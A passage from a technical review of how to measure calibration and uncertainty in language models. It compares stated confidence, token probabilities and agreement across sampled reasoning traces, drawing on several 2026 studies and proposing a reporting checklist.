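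## Stated and token confidence compared on the same answers

Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities disagree about which is better calibrated. It is hard to tell why, because changing the prompt usually changes the answers too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoided this problem by keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changing only how they measured the token probability. They found that the text before the answer can determine which readout looks better.

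### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B, and Qwen3.5-9B with thinking switched off. Each model answered between 734 and 1,155 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), and four subjects from MMLU. They call each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset a setting.

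Kim and Kang used a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct, so the reply contained both the answer and the stated confidence. They then placed the same answer after three different texts and took the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which they call the token score.

| Context | Prompt | Start of the reply, before the answer |
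|---|---|---|
| Bare | The question, then "Answer:" | Nothing |
| Answer slot | The question | "Answer:" |
| Guess slot | The request for a guess and a probability | "Guess:" |

The model produced its answer in the guess slot. In the other two contexts, the token score applies to an answer the model might never have given there.

For any metric $M$, the gap between the two readouts in context $X$ is

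$$g_X=M(\text{stated})-M(\text{token}_X)$$

A positive gap means that the token score is better calibrated if $M$ is ECE, but that stated confidence ranks answers better if $M$ is AUROC. Moving from the bare context to the guess slot changes the gap by

$$\Delta g=g_{\text{guess}}-g_{\text{bare}}=M(\text{token}_{\text{bare}})-M(\text{token}_{\text{guess}})$$

Stated confidence cancels out, so the whole shift comes from the token score.

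### The context can reverse the comparison

The ECE gap moved by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size in the bare context (0.304). The AUROC gap moved by 0.189, more than its average size of 0.145. The better readout changed in 8 of the 20 settings under each metric, counting only cases where the 95% intervals exclude zero in both contexts. By comparison, switching to a different ECE estimator changed the ECE gap by only 0.005 to 0.027.

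| Readout | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, answer slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, guess slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The mean ECE of the token score is almost the same in the bare context and the guess slot because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The average token score rises from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the guess slot, so it goes from mostly underconfident to overconfident. If every answer had the average score, ECE would fall from 0.55 to 0.03 for a model that is right 70% of the time, and rise from 0.15 to 0.43 for one that is right 30% of the time. The results follow this pattern, with the guess slot giving the better ECE in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50% and in none with accuracy below 50%.

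AUROC improved in all 20 settings, so the context changes how answers rank by confidence as well as the overall confidence level. Kim and Kang found shifts at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

### The instruction matters most

The guess slot differs from the answer slot in both the prompt and the word before the answer. To separate their effects, Kim and Kang scored the same answers under every combination of four prompts and the two words.

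| Prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Confidence prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

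Most of the improvement comes from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability raises the scores after "Guess:" but barely changes how they rank answers. On average, the token score ranks answers worse than stated confidence (AUROC 0.702) when the prompt is the question alone, and better with any of the other prompts. Describing a prompt only as one that "did not ask for confidence" therefore omits the most important detail, which is whether it asked for only a short guess.

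The likely explanation is the format of the reply. If the prompt is just "What is the capital of Australia?", a chat model may well begin with "The capital of Australia is". "Canberra" then has a low probability as the first word, however confident the model is in that answer. An instruction to answer briefly rules out most of these openings. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. The bare multiple-choice prompt already specified a single-letter answer, and the context changed the ECE gap by 0.057 or less for four of the five models.

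The token score also tends to rank answers best when computed in the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using the short-guess instruction. For these answers, the token score's AUROC was 0.775 under that instruction, 0.730 in the guess slot and 0.573 in the bare context.

Recalibration doesn't remove the problem. A map fitted and tested in the bare context gave an average Brier score of 0.196. Using a map fitted in the guess slot instead raised the score by 0.124 to 0.320, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

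### Stated confidence depends on the wording too

Kim and Kang also replaced the model's guess with their own answer and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, they supplied two accepted forms of each correct answer, the dataset's main form and the first alias on its list. Stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form, which was much closer to how the models usually phrase their answers.

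Across all four datasets, the correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of pairs, the two received the same confidence. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question.

Small models may be unusually bad at stating their confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only 3–13% of numeric ratings fell below the top of the scale, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Stated confidence might therefore compare better with token scores in larger models. The context shift would remain, because it doesn't depend on stated confidence.

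### A reporting checklist

Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies, covering 15 methods, that compare stated confidence with a probability-based score. Nine methods obtained the score with a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six used a prompt that did. For four of the 15, Kim and Kang had to infer which kind of prompt was used from the description of the method.

They propose a checklist for such comparisons. The last column below extends it to reasoning models, which they did not test.

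| Item | What to report | Addition for a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | Thinking mode, token limit and sampling temperature |
| Scored answer | That the token score and the label both use the model's own answer | Which trace the answer came from |
| Scoring context | The full prompt, including the chat template, and where the answer starts | Whether the context includes the trace, and how much of it |
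| Token aggregation | How the token probabilities are combined | Whether tokens from the trace count |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and the answer format | What happens to traces that reach no answer |
| Metrics | A ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE | AUROC of trace length, as a baseline |
| ECE estimator | The estimator and its bins | None |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap | Resampling by question if there are several traces per question |
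| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording | Whether the model also sees a trace |

The rule about the scored answer matters because scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own can make the token score look better than it is. The score is then high when the model is right, because the two answers often match, and low when the model is wrong, because the reference is an answer it didn't choose. The score therefore contains information from the answer key. In the guess slot, this substitution raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783.

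*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the scoring context belongs on the list. For stated confidence, it prompts the model at the end of the conversation that produced the answer. For token confidence, it puts only the question and the answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability of "True". If the conversation contains working, the model sees it only when stating its confidence, so a difference between the two readouts could come from the text available for each.

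That study also excludes replies that can't be parsed and replies where neither "True" nor "False" is among the most likely tokens. The checklist should cover such exclusions because they can bias the results. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, parsing failed for 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of incorrect ones.

### What carries over to reasoning models

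The dependence on context applies to any language model, but the size of the shift may differ when a model reasons before answering. Kim and Kang say they did not test that case.

Their practical advice may not apply to reasoning models either. When a model scores its own answer, they recommend using the prompt that produced it, where the token score ranked answers best. For a reasoning model, that context includes the trace, and the answer's probability after the trace is often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Leaving out the trace avoids this, but the score then measures how likely the model is to give the answer without working it out.

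A fair comparison would also give both readouts the same trace, or remove it from both.

Token probabilities can still be useful after a trace. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as detectors of unsafe content and hallucinations, and measured how many real cases they caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the others. With thinking on, stated confidence caught 15.5% of the real cases, up from 10% with thinking off, but token probabilities caught more. A limit this strict requires fine distinctions among the highest scores. Token probabilities can distinguish 0.9990 from 0.9999, whereas a model would probably state the same confidence for both.

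Kim and Kang obtained the answer and the stated confidence in the same reply, which may also affect the result. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, and another that separates high from low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence together, they pointed opposite ways. This result is about activations, but it suggests caution in comparing ratings from the two kinds of prompt.

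### Confidence as a predictor of decisions

Stated confidence and token probability may not measure the same thing, even when their contexts match. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues altered a model's activations just after its answer, which substantially shifted its stated confidence. Altering them just before the answer, at the position that produces the probabilities for the first answer token, had no detectable effect. The model therefore doesn't seem to get its stated confidence by reading off the probability of its answer.

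At Google DeepMind, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence predicts a model's later decisions better than it predicts whether the model is right. The experiment has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer, and rates the answer on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
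3. In another call, it sees the question and answer again, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

The rating prompt doesn't mention the later decision. Reasoning models also receive their trace as input in steps 2 and 3. The standard decision prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

Kumaran defines the decision-truth gap as

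$$\Delta_{DT}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first AUROC is the chance that a random answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a random answer it withholds. The second compares correct and incorrect answers in the same way. For GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, the first is 0.96 and the second is 0.77, so stated confidence predicts whether the model commits to an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

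Kumaran tested four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B. They answered questions from SimpleQA with four options added, MMLU-Pro, the hard part of SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very difficult, free-form questions. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. In 13 of them, the 95% interval excluded zero. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on HLE, where nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale.

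Four models without thinking gave similar results on two datasets, with a median gap of 0.13 for the ten-class ratings and 0.02 for token probabilities. A neutral decision prompt produced the same pattern in these models, but Kumaran did not try it with the reasoning models.

Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of 0.011 on MMLU-Pro, but this doesn't show that its ratings track correctness. It got 94% of the questions right, so always choosing the 95% class would also have given an ECE of about 0.01.

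### Token probabilities at 95% of the trace

Kumaran also needed token probabilities for the reasoning models, but these are often saturated once the trace is complete. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran therefore cut the trace at 95% of its length, asked the model for its current answer in a fixed format, and read the probability of each option. Temperature scaling, fitted on separate questions, then gave the calibrated probability of the model's final answer. The forced answer did not replace the final answer.

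Cutting the trace at 95% did little to avoid saturation, because the average probability of the most likely option was already above 0.99 at that point on both datasets. This is consistent with Scalena and colleagues' finding that the probability usually jumps well before the end of a trace.

On SuperGPQA, by contrast, Gemini had often not settled on an option 95% of the way through the trace, and token probabilities there separated right from wrong answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Kumaran therefore used the end of the trace, where the AUROC was 0.58. HLE has no answer options, so its token confidence comes from the probability of the generated answer.

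| Model | Dataset | Where token probability was read | Correctness AUROC, stated | Correctness AUROC, token | Decision-truth gap, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 95% of trace | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 95% of trace | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA | End of trace | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | Generated answer | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
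| Qwen3-235B | SimpleQA | 95% of trace | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU-Pro | 95% of trace | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | SuperGPQA | End of trace | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations with token probabilities available. In the models without thinking, token probabilities always did better. Kumaran's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the trace, so the probabilities at one position reflect only a small part of it. The rating prompt, however, includes the whole trace, with any doubts and rejected alternatives.

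Some of the token readings may also be faulty. Qwen3 got 87% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so probabilities close to 1 would give an ECE of about 0.13. The published ECE is 0.386, even after temperature scaling, so many of the final answers must have had a low probability 95% of the way through the trace. Either the model often changed its answer in the last 5%, or the procedure didn't read the option probabilities correctly.

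Weak readings like these can also produce a small decision-truth gap. The median gap for token probabilities in reasoning models was close to zero, but random numbers would also have a gap of zero, because they predict correctness and abstention equally badly. Qwen3's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.59 for both outcomes on all three datasets, so their small gap is not evidence that they track correctness.

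### Does stated confidence report readiness to commit?

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly a report of how ready the model is to commit to its answer. Kumaran also considers the objection that a decision-truth gap can appear even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. The model might abstain whenever that estimate falls below a threshold.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%. It commits to the first group and abstains on the second. The last column subtracts the mean confidence of right answers (0.78) or wrong answers (0.66).

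| Stated confidence | Correct? | Answers | Decision | Confidence minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 90 | Commit | +0.12 |
| 0.9 | No | 10 | Commit | +0.24 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 60 | Abstain | −0.18 |
| 0.6 | No | 40 | Abstain | −0.06 |

Stated confidence predicts the decision perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because right and wrong answers occur at both confidence values. The decision-truth gap is therefore 0.30, larger than any Kumaran found in a reasoning model, even though the stated confidence is an ideal estimate of correctness.

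Kumaran tries to rule out this explanation with a residual analysis. For the models without thinking, the analysis fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token confidence, and takes the residual, the part the line doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence contains only evidence about correctness plus noise, the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention. The residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

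This rules out one version of the objection, in which the decision depends only on the evidence in the token probabilities and the rating adds unrelated noise. It doesn't rule out the version that Kumaran describes, in which the model abstains when its stated confidence is too low. To see why, write stated confidence as

$$V=T+E$$

where $T$ is evidence about correctness and $E$ is everything else. If the model abstains when $V$ is below a threshold, a low $E$ makes abstention more likely. The residual will then predict abstention but not correctness, whether $E$ is noise or readiness to commit.

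The analysis shows that the ratings and decisions share something that the token probabilities don't capture and that doesn't help predict correctness. It could be readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. For example, if a model overrates its knowledge of chemistry, it will give its chemistry answers high ratings and also commit to them too often.

The prompts may contribute to this shared component. The rating and decision prompts are identical up to and including the model's answer, while the token probabilities come from the earlier call in which the model chose that answer. A quirk in how the model processes the shared text could affect both its rating and its decision. To test this, one could add a third question after the same text, such as whether the answer is true, and read the token probability of "True".

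Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B with thinking turned off. Using activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen the decision prompt, a simple classifier predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Pushing the activations towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the component shared with token confidence. This is good evidence that ratings and decisions draw on a common internal state, though that state could still be an inaccurate estimate of correctness.

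The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. For these models, Kumaran removed the parts of stated confidence that correctness labels and token confidence could predict, and found that the remainder kept a median of 87% of stated confidence's power to predict abstention. In the invented example, subtracting the mean confidence for right and wrong answers still leaves every committed answer with a higher value than every withheld one, so all the predictive power remains. Removing token confidence as well would make no difference if token confidence were nearly the same for every answer.

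The residual analysis depends on token confidence capturing most of the evidence about correctness. But in six of the seven combinations, stated confidence made a larger unique contribution to predicting correctness than token confidence, so the residual probably still contains evidence about correctness. For reasoning models, Kumaran reports only how well the residual predicts abstention, so the thresholding explanation remains possible.

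Changing the penalty for an error could help separate the two interpretations. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A higher penalty should reduce readiness to commit without changing an estimate of correctness.

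*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in stated confidence or in the decision to answer. The stable confidence suggests that it reflects an estimate of correctness more than readiness to commit to an answer. But a model that used this estimate sensibly would have abstained more often as the penalty rose. At high penalties, the models lost far more points than they would have if they had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

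Other studies also find that a model's confidence ratings can disagree with its actions. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model expressed certainty in 80% of the situations where it should have been uncertain when it gave a numeric rating, but in only 27% when it could abstain. This is consistent with the decision-truth gap, since ratings can be too high overall and still be lower for the answers a model withholds.

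*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) is harder to reconcile with a general readiness to commit. Models often placed bets that conflicted with their stated confidence, failed to use a search tool when their confidence was low, and defended low-confidence answers when a user challenged them. Kumaran's results show that stated confidence predicts one decision, made from nearly the same prompt as the rating, but not that it would predict how the model bets, searches or responds to a challenge.

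## Agreement across sampled traces

Measuring agreement across traces can reveal conflicts that no single trace shows, but each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another full trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra traces improve agreement and stated confidence as uncertainty estimates.

### What each extra trace adds

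The study covers three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Three of its 17 tasks are in maths, eight are in science and related subjects, and six are in the humanities and other subjects. Each model answered every question ten times and gave a confidence from 1 to 100 each time. To estimate the result for $K$ traces, Del and colleagues drew $K$ of the ten at random for every question, computed the AUROC over all questions, and averaged it over many draws.

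Suppose the $K$ traces give answers $a_i$ with stated confidences $c_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\hat{a}$ be the most common answer, chosen at random if there is a tie. Agreement $A$ is the share of traces that reach $\hat{a}$, and averaged stated confidence $V$ uses only those traces:

$$V=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat{a}]}{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat{a}]}$$

The mix gives them equal weight, $\tfrac{1}{2}A+\tfrac{1}{2}V$. These are the average AUROCs over models and tasks:

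| Readout | Traces | Maths | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mix | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

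Outside maths, agreement needed about five traces to match the confidence stated after a single one. A mix of the two did better with two traces than either alone did with eight, in all three averages and on 14 of the 17 tasks.

Agreement starts low partly because it is so coarse. With two traces it is either 0.5 or 1, and the AUROC of a score with only two values is

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(r-w)$$

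where $r$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that get the higher value. The maths result of 0.706 therefore means that the two traces agreed about 41 percentage points more often when the answer was right. That is a useful signal, but it leaves a huge number of ties.

Stated confidence can break those ties. In the mix, a disagreement between two traces lowers the score by 0.25, while an increase in stated confidence from 0.8 to 1 raises it by only 0.1. If most stated values lie in that range, the mix sorts answers first by agreement and then by stated confidence. This would help explain why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC for almost any weighting that kept both signals.

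A second trace doesn't improve accuracy, because when the two traces disagree, the answer is chosen at random. Accuracy in maths was 89.6% with one or two traces and 91.9% with eight, so the AUROCs for different numbers of traces are calculated on slightly different sets of answers.

### Tasks that the averages hide

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight traces. This holds on average, but at eight traces agreement was ahead on four tasks, narrowly in physics and engineering and clearly in law and on the AIME maths competition.

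| Task | Questions | Stated, 2 traces | Agreement, 2 traces | Stated, 8 traces | Agreement, 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 0.672 | 0.826 | 0.817 | 0.900 |
| MMLU-Pro maths | 1,351 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.849 | 0.776 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.775 | 0.707 |
| MMLU-Pro law | 1,101 | 0.585 | 0.614 | 0.594 | 0.668 |

AIME has 60 of the 2,730 maths questions but a third of the weight in the maths average. Without it, the averages for two traces would be 0.765 for stated confidence and 0.647 for agreement, instead of nearly equal.

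The AIME result is also fragile. With eight traces, gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of the problems right, so its AUROC depends on roughly one wrong answer. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, stated confidence did better than agreement (0.952 against 0.897). The prompt may also have put stated confidence at a disadvantage, because it told the models to focus on their hedging and self-correction. Del and colleagues found that a simpler request substantially improved stated confidence on AIME.

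The law result is better supported. Agreement did better for all three models, with both two and eight traces, on more than a thousand questions. The models got only about half of these questions right, and their stated confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The published error margins are too narrow for comparing tasks or predicting results on new questions, because they reflect only the variation from drawing eight traces out of a pool of ten. Any two draws share at least six traces, and the questions are always the same.

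### From a ranking to a probability

Del and colleagues report AUROC rather than ECE because neither readout has a trustworthy scale. Stated confidence is often too high, and agreement is a count whose possible values depend on $K$. The AUROCs above therefore don't show whether 80% agreement means an 80% chance that the answer is right.

We have to decide which answer agreement applies to before we can measure its calibration. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of its traces and answer B in the other 40%, and we sample five traces.

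| Agreement | How often it occurs | How often the majority answer is A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57.6% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 33.6% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 8.8% | 88% |

The expected majority share is 0.70, although the model gives its most likely answer only 60% of the time. The majority share is biased upwards because it counts whichever answer is most common in the sample. It also can't fall below $1/K$, or below one quarter on a question with four options.

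If A is correct, the majority answer is right 68% of the time, so an average agreement of 0.70 looks well calibrated. If B is correct, the majority answer is right only 32% of the time, and agreement is 38 points too high. Using more traces removes the bias in agreement but doesn't make it calibrated. With 101 traces, agreement would be close to 0.6, but the majority would choose A about 98% of the time. Agreement approaches the probability that a single trace gives A, not the probability that the vote is right. This single-trace probability is the averaged $p(y\mid x)$ from the discussion of token probabilities.

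If a product picks one of the five traces at random and shows the user its answer, that answer differs from the majority answer 30% of the time in this example. In those cases, the agreement score is for an answer the user never received.

One remedy is to take the answer the user sees and compute the share of other traces that match it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that this share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives that answer. In the example, its expected value is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each match or mismatch is also an unbiased observation, so the method doesn't need many samples for any one question. It pools observations over many questions and fits a map from a score that takes less compute to expected agreement. The map predicts how often the model repeats an answer, but measuring how often such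 answers are correct requires questions with known answers.

Weighted voting can change which answer gets scored. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each trace's vote by the model's confidence in it, so a minority answer could win. They tested nine ordinary models and found that the best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for voting. They attribute this to calibration mostly concerning differences between questions. A score that is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one can be perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

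### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes is simple when answers are option letters or numbers. Free-form answers must first be grouped by meaning, as in the semantic entropy that Podolak and Verma used. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe using a separate language model to check whether two answers imply each other, and grouping them only if they do.

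Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, and another ten fall into one group of six and four single answers. Agreement is 0.6 in both cases. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in the first case and 1.23 in the second, because in the second the four answers outside the largest group all differ from one another.

The grouping can separate answers that belong together or merge answers that should stay apart. "In the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" implies "at Versailles", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict two-way test separates two answers that may both be correct. Wang and Zhang also warn that answers with similar meanings can differ in a crucial detail, such as a date. For a reasoning model, it makes sense to compare only the final answers, since two traces can reach the same answer by different routes.

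Like most scores computed over a whole trace, semantic entropy has to be converted to a confidence before its ECE can be measured. With ten samples, $1-S/\ln 10$ converts the two entropies above to confidences of 0.61 and 0.47, while $e^{-S}$ gives 0.41 and 0.29. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset to tune such conversions and other settings. They also note that the answer being scored often comes from a separate low-temperature run rather than from the samples used to compute the entropy.

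### When every trace repeats the same error

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its agreement is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, so you can't detect the mistake by drawing more samples.

Althoubi summarizes a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues sampled fifteen answers per question and separated errors repeated in all fifteen from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varied errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with an AUROC of only 0.46. If the entropy comes from the same samples, the AUROC for repeated errors cannot exceed 0.5, because a repeated error has the lowest possible entropy and no correct answer can have lower.

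Reasoning seems to make repeated errors more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, taking eight samples per question, and estimated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Thinking raised average $C$ in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.590 to 0.771. Thinking also makes a model more accurate, so the questions it still gets wrong may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To control for this, Althoubi compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without thinking. The increase remained in all nine combinations with enough questions.

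However, the total number of confident errors does not necessarily rise, because the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but when it does make one, disagreement among its samples is less likely to reveal it.

In Del and colleagues' results on GSM8K, agreement for Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of 0.570 with two traces and only 0.597 with eight. The model seems to have repeated its wrong answers almost as consistently as its right ones, although errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern.

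### How well calibrated agreement is

The two main studies of this question reach very different conclusions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) finds agreement well calibrated on scientific questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) finds it badly overconfident, including on GPQA, one of the first study's benchmarks.

Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from seven ordinary models and five reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt. They applied four readouts to the same responses:

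- agreement
- stated confidence
- the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer
- claim-conditioned probability, which scores each token by whether its likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the scores.

Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence and the probability of "True" clustered near the top of the scale, and the fourth method's long products shrank towards zero. Stated confidence was somewhat better for the gpt-oss reasoning models on hard questions. The paper plots the ECE comparison without listing the values.

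The format of the multiple-choice questions probably lowered agreement's calibration error. The models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, instead of choosing one, and agreement measured how consistently they repeated each judgement. Suppose a model prefers the same option every time it answers a given question, and that option is wrong on 40% of the questions. If we score its choices, agreement is 1 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.40. If we score separate judgements, each wrong choice produces two errors (accepting a wrong option and rejecting the right one) and two correct rejections. Accuracy is then 0.8 and the ECE is 0.20, although the model's preferred options haven't changed. This doesn't apply to the benchmark's arithmetic questions, which have free numerical answers.

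The exact definition of the score is also unclear. The paper's formula compares a response with the other nine, but the values it lists, from 0.1 to 1.0, fit the share of all ten responses, including the one being scored, that give the same answer. An answer that appears in only one trace would score 0 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second.

Ding sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA, which has four options per question, and used the majority answer's share of the samples as its confidence. These are not reasoning models, so the results may not carry over to models that are. ECE ranged from 0.22 to 0.41. For GPT-4.1, the largest model, average agreement was 0.89, but the accuracy of the majority answer was only 0.48. Even when at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. With 50 samples, the majority share is biased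 upward only slightly, so most of the gap between agreement and accuracy must come from repeated errors. Ding also shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions.

The data came from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions, and again found an ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

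Ding also compared several readouts on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Readout | ECE |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.32 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.13 |

Agreement had no clear advantage over stated confidence here, and stated confidence could be read for only 39 of the 50 questions. The low ECE of the combined score may be a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, which is close to this model's accuracy on GPQA. The combined score could therefore have a low ECE even if it ranked the answers poorly.

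These results don't contradict Del and colleagues' finding that stated confidence usually ranks answers better than agreement does, because a score can rank answers well even when it is poorly calibrated. Del and colleagues also averaged the stated confidence over several traces, and compared answers to whole questions instead of judgements about single options.

### The cost in traces

Averaging stated confidence over $K$ traces requires $K$ full traces, just as measuring agreement does. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per trace, so eight traces could use up to 480,000 tokens on one question. In Müller and colleagues' benchmark, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 6,827 tokens per response on GPQA. At that length, ten samples for each of the four options come to about 273,000 tokens per question. Taubenfeld and colleagues' request for a confidence rating added only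 about 20 tokens to a finished response.

The traces can run in parallel, so waiting time needn't grow as much as total token use. But a fixed token budget allows fewer long traces than short ones. When Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low effort with equal budgets, agreement was much weaker at high effort, which may be partly due to the smaller number of samples.

Two traces seem to give the best trade-off between AUROC and compute in these results. In maths, adding a second trace gave the mix an AUROC 0.129 higher than one stated confidence, and six more traces added only another 0.042. Anyone who can sample only one trace has to rely on stated confidence or on signals within the trace, such as hedges.

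## Hedges in the trace that contradict the final answer

A reasoning model can fill its trace with doubt and then state 95% confidence in its answer, or write a trace without a single "maybe" and then state 60%. Hedges have some effect on stated confidence, since R1-Distill became more overconfident when Yoon and colleagues removed them from its traces. When the two signals still conflict, we have to decide how much weight to give each.

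### Resolved and open doubt

A hedge often concerns an idea that the model later corrects or drops. For example, in two invented traces, a model works out how many handshakes there are if nine people all shake hands with one another.

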